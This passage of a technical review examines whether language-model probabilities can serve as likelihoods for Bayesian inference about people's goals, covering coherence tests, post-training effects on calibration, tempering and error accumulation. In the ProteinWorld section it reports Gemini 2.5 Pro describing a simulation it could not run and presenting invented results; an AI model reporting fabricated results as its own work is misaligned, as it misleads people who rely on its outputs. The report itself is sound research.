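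They tested three rules, with ten scenarios for each. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to one. A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Gemini broke the second rule when it gave a probability of 60% to Russia holding at least 70% of the Donbas but 80% to Russia holding at least 75%. It broke the third when it gave 3% to "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan but 10% to a death toll in "four figures".

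When each question had its own chat, nearly every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. With all the related questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. Any deviation counted as a violation, however small, and the answers contained some random variation, so two separate chats could disagree even about an identical question. The high rates therefore show that violations are common but don't show how large they are.

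These were all verbalized probabilities. Once a model has written 35% in a chat, it can subtract that from 100% to answer the next question. In separate chats, it can't see its first answer when it gives the second, so the two may not add up to 100%.

Token probabilities also depend on what the conversation contains. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten numbers or things and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, they asked in a side branch of the conversation which one the model had chosen. GPT-4o's choice changed in 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with things, although its answers in the game never contradicted one another. Models kept the same choice only if the conversation stated it.

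Systems such as CLIPS and BIP-ALM score each hypothesis in its own prompt, which is more like the separate chats than the shared one. Coherence within a conversation is therefore little evidence that these systems' scores are coherent.

### Twenty Questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues next tested longer series of updates in two games. In 20 Questions, the model identifies an animal from the answers to yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the model rates how well each candidate animal fits all the answers so far, and the program rescales these ratings to add up to one. The reference posterior comes from multiplying the same model's probabilities for each separate answer.

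Suppose the model gives the three answers so far probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 if the animal is a zebra, and 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 if it is a giraffe. The products are 0.729 and 0.243, so the reference posterior for the zebra is 75%. If the model rates the zebra's overall fit at 0.8 and the giraffe's at 0.7, its own posterior for the zebra is only 53%. The test measures the model's consistency with itself, and both posteriors could still be wrong about the animal.

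ProteinWorld has a known correct posterior. The prompt describes eight invented types of protein, the distribution of their properties, and six possible experiments. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one property exactly, and a short formula gives the likelihood. In the hard version, the properties depend on one another and the measurements are noisy, so the likelihood requires simulation.

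The table shows how far the models' posteriors were from the reference. It also compares the probability they gave the true answer with that of a Bayesian agent that chose its own questions or experiments:

| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions | Token probabilities: large divergence, more than 30 points behind the agent | Verbalized: much smaller divergence, Gemma 4 31B mostly consistent for up to 10 questions | Not tested |
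| ProteinWorld, simple | Verbalized: large divergence, more than 30 points behind | Verbalized: divergence near zero, Gemma 4 31B level with the agent | Not tested |
| ProteinWorld, hard | Not reported | Verbalized: large divergence for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Verbalized: divergence near zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro level with the agent |

Without reasoning, stronger models typically gave the most likely protein too low a probability. In one case from the simple version, a measurement of −1.47 favours a protein called Xylocorein over its only serious rival by about 29 to 1, which gives it a posterior probability of 96.7%. Gemma 4 31B without reasoning ranked Xylocorein first but gave it only 64.3%. With reasoning, it wrote out the formula for each protein, applied Bayes' rule and got 96.7%. Weaker models without reasoning did little better than chance.

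Reasoning alone was not enough for the hard version. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, described one that it had no means of running, and reported invented results. When the prompt ruled out simulation, it used rough approximations instead. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a correct program:

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning alone | Reasoning, simulation ruled out | Reasoning and code |
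|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

The zeros are especially harmful in a long series. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can revive a hypothesis with a probability of zero.

Filbry and colleagues infer that programs such as BED-LLM, which do the updating outside the model, may no longer be necessary for modern reasoning models.

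### What reasoning repairs

Reasoning helps when the prompt states a well-defined calculation, but on open questions it can make beliefs less Bayesian. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) followed models as they reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. A second model estimated the degree of belief expressed at each step, so these numbers are neither token probabilities nor verbalized probabilities.

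The Martingale Score, which should be zero, is the slope of the line that predicts each change in belief from the belief before it. A score of 0.1 means that a belief of 0.8 is predicted to rise by 0.05 more per step than a belief of 0.3, whatever arguments come up. The score was positive in 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning, so the models tended to become more convinced of whatever they already favoured. Random noise in the second model's estimates would push the slope below zero, so it can't easily explain this result. In forecasting, setups with larger violations also had worse Brier scores. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and He and colleagues did not systematically study newer training methods for reasoning.

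The successes in ProteinWorld don't show that token probabilities are reliable likelihoods either. The prompt supplied every distribution needed to compute the likelihoods, so the model only had to do the calculation. There is no formula for the probability that someone baking a cake will ask for the big bowl, so a robot would still need a source for that number even if it could write a perfect program for Bayes' rule.

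In 20 Questions, the models had to supply the likelihoods themselves, but Filbry and colleagues measured these with token probabilities when reasoning was off and verbalized probabilities when it was on. The improvement therefore can't be credited to reasoning alone, and it doesn't show that the token probabilities got better.

Even the results without reasoning offer some encouragement for structured inference. The Bayesian agent that beat the models by more than 30 points took its likelihoods from the same models' token probabilities for single answers and multiplied them in ordinary code. Those likelihoods identified animals far better than the models' own overall judgements did. But a language model also gave the answers in the game, from almost the same prompt that produced the likelihoods, so a model's likelihoods will fit the behaviour of a person in a kitchen less closely.

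## What do RLHF and other post-training do to the probabilities?

Reward-based post-training makes highly rated texts more probable, even if people rarely write them. For the most common form of this training, we can work out exactly how the reward affects a likelihood ratio.

### How the reward enters a likelihood ratio

Let p₀(y | x) be the model before the reinforcement learning, r(x, y) the reward for writing text y after prompt x, and q the new model. For each prompt, the training tries to maximise

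average reward under q − β × KL(q ‖ p₀)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from p₀. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible q is

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all texts y, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives line by line, moves the reward inside the logarithm of the penalty. The objective then becomes

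β × log Z(x) − β × KL(q ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if q equals p*, so p* is the optimum. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. An ideally post-trained model has therefore already been updated on the assumption that the text will earn a high reward.

In the version of the formula that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use, every prompt has its own Z. An inference system puts each hypothesis in a different prompt, so these constants don't cancel:

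log [p*(e | h₁) / p*(e | h₂)] = log [p₀(e | h₁) / p₀(e | h₂)] + [r(h₁, e) − r(h₂, e)] / β − [log Z(h₁) − log Z(h₂)]

The first term on the right is the original log likelihood ratio. The second is the difference between the rewards for the same sentence after the two prompts. The third depends on everything else the model could have written after each prompt. The second and third terms are not evidence about the person's goal.

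A small β magnifies the effect of the reward. Suppose the request for the big bowl favours baking by 2 nats, the reward for that request is 0.3 higher after the tea prompt than after the baking prompt, and β is 0.1. If the normalizing constants are equal, this difference adds 3 nats in favour of tea, so odds of 7.4 to 1 for baking become 2.7 to 1 for tea. Real reward differences can be much larger. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one public reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Even with β = 1, the gap between the plain and hedged scores would multiply the odds of a plain statement over a hedged one by about 360.

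The normalizing constants can do harm even if the reward ignores the goal. Suppose a person can ask only for flour or for milk, and the training gives a request for milk 1 point more than a request for flour under either goal, with β = 0.5. Each prompt then multiplies the probability of milk by e² ≈ 7.4 before rescaling:

| Request | Baking | Tea | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour, before training | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.0 for baking |
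| Flour, after training | 0.119 | 0.015 | 8.0 for baking |
| Milk, before training | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 for tea |
| Milk, after training | 0.881 | 0.985 | 1.1 for tea |

The training shifts both ratios towards baking by a factor of 1.6, and this shift compounds with every request. In ten independent requests, someone making tea will on average ask for milk nine times and flour once. These requests favour tea by about 40 to 1 under the original probabilities, but favour baking by about 3 to 1 under the post-trained ones. The robot therefore becomes more certain of the wrong goal as it hears more requests.

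A designer usually can't subtract the added terms, because that would require the reward function and a sum over all possible texts. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the optimal model stays the same if the reward changes by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The split between the reward term and the constants is therefore partly arbitrary, and only their total has a definite value. A designer who has the model from before the reinforcement learning can measure this total by scoring the same request with both models, but could then just use the earlier model's scores.

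Real training only approximates the formula. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early, and a model whose training stops early has not reached p*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if β is zero, the objective does not include the original model. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum then puts all the probability on the texts with the highest reward, so anything else a person says has zero probability under every hypothesis. The starting model p₀ is also usually not a base model, because developers have already fine-tuned it on examples of good answers.

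The formula also doesn't fully match the robot's problem, because the rewards are for an assistant's replies, while the robot needs to predict what a person will say. The formula doesn't show how much training on replies changes those predictions, so this has to be measured.

### Calibration before and after

Most measurements so far have tested answers to questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and calibration improved with size. A model trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated on the same kind of test.

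OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report documented the same effect in 2023. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in the reports on nine newer models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. A designer who wants to know how post-training affected a current model therefore has to rely on outside tests, most of which use models with public weights.

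Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of the training from that of the chat format, in which the prompt marks who is speaking. They gave exam questions from MMLU to the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Their expected calibration error (ECE) covers the probabilities of all four options, not only the chosen one:

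| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, instruction tuning raised calibration error by 13 points and the chat format added almost 3 more, although accuracy also rose. The error rose less for the larger model in each family. Families differ so much that knowing a model is instruction-tuned is little help in predicting how miscalibrated it is.

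Calibration after post-training seems to depend on the kind of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, measuring confidence over meanings as in their other experiments. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method of learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was much worse calibrated. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, which gives a reason to expect calibration from training on texts but not from training on preferences.

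Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer, for example to a maths problem, doesn't solve the problem of overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this training made models more confident and more overconfident on maths benchmarks, where all the models tested had an ECE above 0.3. A model maximises its reward by always giving its most probable answer, so Wagner and Abend regard such overconfidence as an intended result.

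In the one controlled test, rewarding a model for pleasing the user had no clear effect on its calibration, despite the paper's title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026). Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it, and a bonus for confident language. On 1,000 exam questions, the ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after neutral fine-tuning on trivia, and 0.103 after the sycophancy training. The increase of 0.006 over the original model could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

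The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect, since the confidence intervals are about 0.05 wide. It also provides little evidence about the step from a base model to a chat model, because Sahoo calls the starting point a base model but attributes its resistance to sycophancy to earlier instruction tuning.

### One answer instead of a distribution

All these studies measure whether a model's confidence in an answer matches its accuracy. A likelihood instead requires the right probability for each thing a person might say, including less common ones. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) come closer to testing this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked models to sample one outcome at a time from a stated distribution, such as A with probability 70% and B with 30%, and repeated each request 200 times.

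GPT-4o answered A every time. When they swapped the two probabilities, its answer moved to B. They measured errors by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, which is 0.3 in this example. Over five targets, the instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse than their base versions:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
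|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

For OLMo 2, whose developers have released every stage of training, the error rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after fine-tuning on example answers, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. More training on ordinary material did not cause a similar rise. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further, mainly on code, had an error of 0.168. Jang and colleagues also scaled the instruction-tuning update up and down before adding it to a base model's weights. The error rose with the size of the update, which is good evidence that the update itself is the cause.

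The damage from fine-tuning on examples doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, because the two tests measure different things. If each example gives one good answer, a model can learn to concentrate its probability on one answer and still be right about as often as the probabilities it assigns. It will then be calibrated on trivia, but useless for estimating how often people choose the second most common option.

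GPT-4o's two most probable answers differed by between 3.75 and more than 16 nats, depending on the target. Gaps this large can greatly inflate a likelihood ratio. Suppose one hypothesis gives answer A a probability of 70% and B 30%, and another reverses them. Observing A should then favour the first hypothesis by 2.3 to 1. If the model instead prefers A by 3.75 nats under the first hypothesis and B by 3.75 nats under the second, its ratio still favours the first, but by about 43 to 1. With gaps of 14 nats, the ratio is over a million to 1.

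Jang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o descriptions of survey respondents and asked for each person's answer to opinion questions. A description in the prompt works like a hypothesis, so the probability of an answer is close to the kind of likelihood that an inference system needs. For 57% of the person-question pairs they asked 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. Real people with the same sex, age, education, party and so on often disagree. A system that used these probabilities would treat some answers as almost impossible even though a sizeable minority of such people give them.

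Some information about the distribution survives post-training. GPT-4o's average error on the stated targets was 0.03 when it was asked to write out the probabilities and 0.52 when it produced one outcome at a time.

Post-training can also improve likelihood ratios. In the coin experiments by Gupta and colleagues, instruction-tuned models adjusted somewhat more to a stated bias than base models did. Fine-tuning on recorded actions also made BIP-ALM much more accurate. A base model is the safer starting point for likelihoods, but only a test on the task can show whether its ratios are better than the post-trained version's.

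### What a temperature can repair

The simplest correction for overconfidence is to divide a model's scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities. This raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Kadavath and colleagues found that T = 2.5 largely corrected their RLHF model's calibration on three evaluations.

The reward formula shows when this should work. If the reward for a text is c times its original log probability, then p* is proportional to p₀ raised to the power 1 + c/β. Training then only sharpens the distribution, and a temperature of T = 1 + c/β exactly reverses the sharpening. With T = 2.5, for example, training turns probabilities of 70% and 30% into 89% and 11%, and the temperature turns them back. The reward plausibly follows roughly this pattern on exam questions, where raters often prefer the answers to which the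 model already gave the highest probability.

Correcting with temperature does not work if the reward favours some texts for other reasons. In the flour and milk example, the original model gave the two requests equal probability under baking, and the trained model gives them 12% and 88%. No finite temperature can make them equal again. At T = 2.5, flour favours baking by 2.0 to 1 and milk favours tea by 1.2 to 1. The tea maker's ten requests then correctly favour tea, but only by 3 to 1, compared with 40 to 1 under the original model.

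A single temperature also can't correct the probabilities if the distortion differs between questions. Converting a log-probability gap of 3.75 nats into probabilities of 70% and 30% takes a temperature of 4.4, while a gap of 14 nats takes about 17. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that models still preferred emphatic expressions to hedged ones at the highest temperature. Kadavath and colleagues themselves warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that a temperature can't remove.

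More flexible corrections need more data. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) lets the temperature vary from token to token. Sahoo used matrix scaling, which replaces each option's log score with a weighted combination of all the options' log scores, so it can change which option ranks first. Weights learned from 200 questions reduced the ECE on the other 800 from 0.101 to 0.060 for the untouched model and from 0.107 to 0.042 for the sycophantic one.

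The neutrally fine-tuned model did slightly better still, at 0.037, which Sahoo interprets as a sign of lasting damage. This reading is hard to defend because the sycophantic model also ended up better calibrated than the untouched one. Matrix scaling also requires a fixed list of options and questions with known answers, so it could suit a robot that offers four buttons but not one that listens to open-ended speech.

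### Training that keeps or restores calibration

A reward can include calibration, at least indirectly. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) have a model write ten solutions to each problem. They rank the solutions by the gap in probability between the top two token choices in the final answer, then train the model to prefer solutions with larger gaps, without checking whether they are correct.

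For a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, the ECE on school maths problems was 12.2 points before this training and 12.5 after it, while ordinary RLHF raised it to 17.8. On ARC Easy, a science test, this training lowered it from 16.1 to 5.1. The model was right 97% of the time on that test, so overconfidence could account for at most 3 points of its ECE, and most of the rest must have been underconfidence, which a reward for confidence reduces. A Qwen model that was right on only 54% of the maths problems improved much less, from 42.9 to 41.9 points. A DPO version of the method raised Gemma's ECE on both tests, so the result also depends on the training algorithm.

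Other methods leave the trained model unchanged. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues change only the prompt. They found that models were more confident in an answer that appeared as their own reply than in the same answer in the user's message. Moving the answer to the user's message and asking whether it was true lowered the average probability of "true" by 16 points and the ECE by 10. This is a reason to test whether a system that scores speech gives a different likelihood ratio when the person's words appear in the user's message instead of the assistant's.

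In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues for keeping preferences out of the probabilities from the start. Suppose missing a danger is four times as bad as a false alarm, and developers weight the training errors accordingly. An ideal model then outputs 50% when the true probability is 20%. Someone who knows the weights can convert the number back. But real training also penalises complexity, which can make a model give nearly the same score to cases with different probabilities, and no later correction can separate them.

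Gans proves that, for a yes-or-no outcome and under certain conditions, training without preferences and applying them when making each decision is at least as good for every decision problem as building them into training. The main condition is that building in the preferences makes extra information less valuable during training. This condition can fail for some choices of weights. People who find it hard to use probabilities may also do better with the preferences built in. That exception matters less for a robot, whose code can compare how bad it would be to fetch the wrong bowl with how bad it would be to ask again.

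### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and the probability of the answer then depends on what the chain contains. If a chain ends with "so she must be baking", the model may give "baking" a probability of 0.99. This is the probability of the answer given that chain. The overall probability is an average over all the chains the model might have written:

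P(answer | question) = Σ_c P(c | question) × P(answer | question, c)

Suppose the model concludes that the person is baking in 60% of its chains of thought and making tea in the other 40%, and assigns its conclusion a probability of 0.99 each time. The overall probability of baking is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60, even though the probability after any one chain is close to 0 or 1.

Studies differ in which of these they measure. Van Niekerk and colleagues measured confidence in the answer after one chain, while Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses per question, which approximates the average. Even with averaging, instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on school maths problems and overconfident on a harder set. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to predict, before it starts reasoning, which answer it will reach.

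The same formula applies to a likelihood, with the hypothesized goal in place of the question and the person's request in place of the answer. The chains of thought must come from prompts that contain the goal but not the request. If the model sees the request while it reasons, its chain of thought can include the words to be scored, and the model will then give them a high probability whatever the goal.

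The average is also hard to estimate for speech. Suppose only one chain in 50 leads the model to predict a request for the big bowl, and the actual request is extremely improbable after any of the others. If we sample 50 chains, there is a 36% chance that none of them leads to that request, and the estimate will be far too low. If this happens under baking but not under tea, the ratio will be wrong by the same factor. Averaging the logarithms instead would make the estimate worse, because the many chains that lead to other predictions would dominate.

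### Access to token probabilities

Most of these checks require token probabilities, and providers of closed models decide how many to reveal. Jang and colleagues could get the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Providers may reveal fewer for newer models, and they can also end access, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the fine-tuned model that CLIPS was compared with.

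A list of the 20 most probable tokens is enough for multiple-choice letters but often too short for scoring what people say. If the interface lets a system continue an unfinished text, the system can submit the prompt with the first part of the request, read off the probability of the next token, and repeat this for every token. But people often choose words outside the top 20. If the least probable token on the list has a probability of 0.001, a missing token has at most that probability. If the missing token has a probability of 0.01 under the other goal, the ratio is at least 10 to 1, with no upper limit.

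If a model's weights are public, anyone can compute all its token probabilities for any text. The developers of the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested have also published the base versions. A designer can therefore score the same requests with both versions and see how many nats post-training adds to each log ratio.

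## How do errors in the scores spread into safety-relevant decisions?

Errors in a log likelihood ratio can range from a few hundredths of a nat, as with alternative tokenizations of a short request, to several nats, as with some post-trained models. The harm depends on how errors in different scores combine and on what the system does with the posterior. Most of the possible failures have only been predicted from arithmetic, but experiments with language models have demonstrated three: stated likelihoods of exactly zero, worse forecasts when code multiplies likelihoods that a model supplied, and agents that don't act on the probabilities they report.

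### How errors add up

For n observations that are independent given the goal, a system computes

computed log-odds = prior log-odds + sum of the true log ratios + sum of the errors

The sum of the errors grows at a rate that depends on where they come from:

- A constant bias of b nats per observation adds up to n × b.
- Independent noise with a standard deviation of σ adds up to a total with a standard deviation of σ × √n, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.
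- The wording error in a goal's prompt, which recurs with every observation, also adds up to n times its size.

Suppose the robot hears 20 requests from someone who is baking, and the true log ratios favour baking by an average of 0.5 nats. Unbiased scores would favour baking by a total of 10 nats, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. If the wording of the tea prompt raises every score under tea by 0.7 nats, each request instead favours tea by an average of 0.2 nats. The total is then 4 nats, or odds of about 55 to 1, in favour of the wrong goal. Different prompt templates moved scores by 2.49 nats in Liu and Chu's tests, much more than the 0.7 nats assumed here.

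A designer knows in advance only roughly how large the errors tend to be. The next table compares independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 nat per request to a shared prompt error with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. It leaves out variation in the evidence itself.

| Requests | True total | Chance that independent noise reverses the result | Chance that a shared error reverses the result |
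|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 nats | 13% | 16% |
| 20 | 10 nats | 1.3% | 16% |
| 80 | 40 nats | about 4 in a million | 16% |

More requests make the independent noise harmless, but the shared error still leads the robot to the wrong goal in 16% of conversations. In those conversations, each further request tends to make the robot more certain of that goal.

### Counting the same evidence several times

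An observation with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a probability of 50% to 80%. If the system receives the same observation in three forms and treats them as independent, it computes odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%.

Errors in the scores can easily spread into safety-relevant decisions when several programs built on one language model each report their assessment of a conversation. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ordinary code should combine such reports by Bayes' rule, so that the language models need not be Bayesian. They acknowledge that reports from models with the same architecture, data or prompts depend on one another, and that treating them as independent can make the posterior overconfident. The code can allow for this by conditioning each report on the earlier ones, or by adding a hidden variable for their shared error.

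Whether earlier evidence can safely be left out of the prompt depends on how much the hypothesis specifies. *BED-LLM* (2025), which chooses questions for a language model to ask, normally scores each answer without the earlier answers in the prompt. That is reasonable in Twenty Questions, because once the animal is fixed, earlier answers do little to help predict the next one. The paper warns against the shortcut when the hypothesis is only a yes or a no. "Wants to bake" is similarly vague. A person who has asked for cocoa is probably making something with chocolate, so a later request for chocolate chips is less surprising, and adds less evidence for baking, than the same request would alone.

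*HINT-Blimp* (Koley, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses pushes and spoken commands to infer where a person wants a robotic blimp to fly. Cameras record the blimp's motion for five seconds after a push, and the measurements are far from independent. The system therefore gives the whole push a fixed maximum weight and divides it among the measurements, so taking more of them with faster cameras would not make the inference more certain.

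### What the posterior converges to

Statisticians call a likelihood model misspecified if none of its hypotheses describes how the data really arose. As data accumulate, the posterior then concentrates on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the real distribution in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a general version of this in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. For two goals and independent requests, the reason is simple. If p is the real distribution of requests and q₁ and q₂ are the model's distributions under the two goals, then

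average of log [q₁(e) / q₂(e)] = KL(p ‖ q₂) − KL(p ‖ q₁)

so each request moves the log-odds, on average, towards the goal with the smaller divergence.

That goal may be wrong. In the earlier example of reward training, a person making tea asks for milk 90% of the time. The trained model assigns milk a probability of 98.5% if the person is making tea and 88.1% if they are baking, so this tea maker's requests fit the baking prediction better. The person's actual request rate diverges from the tea prediction by 0.110 nats and from the baking prediction by 0.002. The odds in favor of baking are 3 to 1 after ten requests and about 48,000 to 1 after 100.

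Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that more data reduces the influence of a bad prior but generally doesn't correct a bad likelihood. A single odd observation can also outweigh many others, because the log score has no lower limit as a probability approaches zero. If nine requests each favour baking over tea by 0.5 nats, and a tenth contains a brand name that the model scores 6 nats lower under baking than under tea, the total favours tea by 1.5 nats.

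Misspecification can make inference too cautious as well as overconfident. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) shows that ranges of uncertainty can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the real distribution. A bias of 0.3 nats against baking in each of the 20 requests would make the inference too cautious, but the right goal would still be ahead by 4 nats instead of 10.

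The convergence result also holds only under certain conditions. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples where the usual assumption that the prior puts some weight near the closest distribution is not enough. In the simulations of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), a regression model wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere, and the posterior moved to ever more complicated models as the data grew. A fixed list of goals avoids this problem, but a system like AutoToM, which can keep adding variables to its own model, might not.

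### What tempering can and can't do

The standard response is to temper the likelihood:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w, with w between 0 and 1

*Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers* (2019) describes the purpose as avoiding overconfident convergence on a poor model. The table shows the effect of w = 0.45 on the robot's 20 requests, starting from even odds. The last two columns show how many requests the robot needs, assuming average evidence, before one goal passes 95% probability.

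| Scores | Odds after 20 requests, w = 1 | Odds after 20 requests, w = 0.45 | Requests to reach 95%, w = 1 | Requests to reach 95%, w = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 22,000 to 1 for baking | 90 to 1 for baking | 6 | 14 |
| Biased by 0.7 nats | 55 to 1 for tea | 6 to 1 for tea | 15 | 33 |

Tempering delays the mistake without correcting it. This is consistent with a proof cited in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025), which shows that the predictions still converge on those of the best-scoring hypothesis as long as the power stays within fixed bounds. Tempering also makes the robot wait more than twice as long when the scores are right. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) notes that w = 1 uses the data optimally if the model is correct, but a lower power can help in small and moderate samples if it is not.

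A power that shrinks as the data grow can do more, because it limits the total weight of the evidence. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) describes "coarsened" posteriors, which allow for data slightly different from those observed and behave roughly like this. With a power of 10 / (10 + n), for example, any number of requests counts as fewer than 10. The biased scores could then give tea at most 2 nats, or a probability of 88%, so the robot would never pass 95% for the wrong goal. The unbiased scores would pass 95% for baking at the 15th request. A large enough bias would still take the robot past 95% for the wrong goal.

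A power of one third exactly corrects for evidence counted three times, turning 64 back into 4. But it also weakens everything the robot heard only once, so Papamarkou and colleagues give each source its own power. The powers have to come from outside the model. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) recommends choosing them by a criterion such as the quality of predictions on test data, because a misspecified model can't be relied on to measure its own error.

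### A test on real forecasts

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared multiplying likelihoods with letting a language model update its own forecast. The forecasting agent searches the web for evidence on yes-or-no questions about future events. In its normal version, the language model reads each batch of results and writes down a new probability along with notes on the evidence. In the Bayesian version, Gemini 3 Flash rates from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the answer turned out to be yes, and does the same for no in a separate call. Code then computes

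log ratio = log [(rating for yes + 0.5) / (rating for no + 0.5)]

and adds the log ratios up, multiplied by a power. The 0.5 prevents a rating of zero from producing an infinite ratio, and it limits any one batch to about 3 nats.

Murphy replayed the same evidence for 80 questions and looked for the power that worked best with each version. Converted to Brier scores, where lower is better, some of the results were:

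| Method | Best power | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability, no evidence | – | 0.136 |
| Ratings of raw results, each on its own | 0.05 | 0.136 |
| Ratings of raw results, given all earlier results | 0 | 0.136 |
| Ratings of summaries, given earlier summaries and notes | 0.35 | 0.117 |
| The language model's own update | – | 0.088 |

A best power of 0 means ignoring the evidence worked better than using the ratings of it at any strength. Even the best Bayesian version achieved only about 40% of the improvement from the model's own updates, even though Murphy chose and tested the powers on the same questions.

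Murphy recommends tempering because search results overlap, so adding up their log ratios counts some evidence more than once. Double counting probably explains part of the result, but ratings that hardly distinguish yes from no would also need a low tempering power. Asking for the log ratio directly worked even worse, giving inflated values that often had the wrong sign. The test used typicality ratings rather than token probabilities, and only 80 questions, so it doesn't show that multiplying token probabilities would do equally badly. It agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that an informal update can beat exact Bayesian calculation.

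### Acting without asking

A user might tell an assistant that manages their files to "get rid of last year's drafts," which could mean archiving them or deleting them permanently. The assistant starts with even odds between the two goals, and its designers let it act without checking with the user when it gives one goal a probability above 95%.

If the true evidence favours deletion by 2 nats, the correct posterior is 88% and the assistant should ask before deleting anything. An error of 1 nat raises the total to 3 nats and the posterior to 95.3%, so the assistant deletes the files, even though about one in eight users who write this way wanted to keep them.

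The threshold follows from the costs. In the set-up of Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and declining to answer earns nothing. Answering is worthwhile if its probability of being right is at least

λ / (1 + λ)

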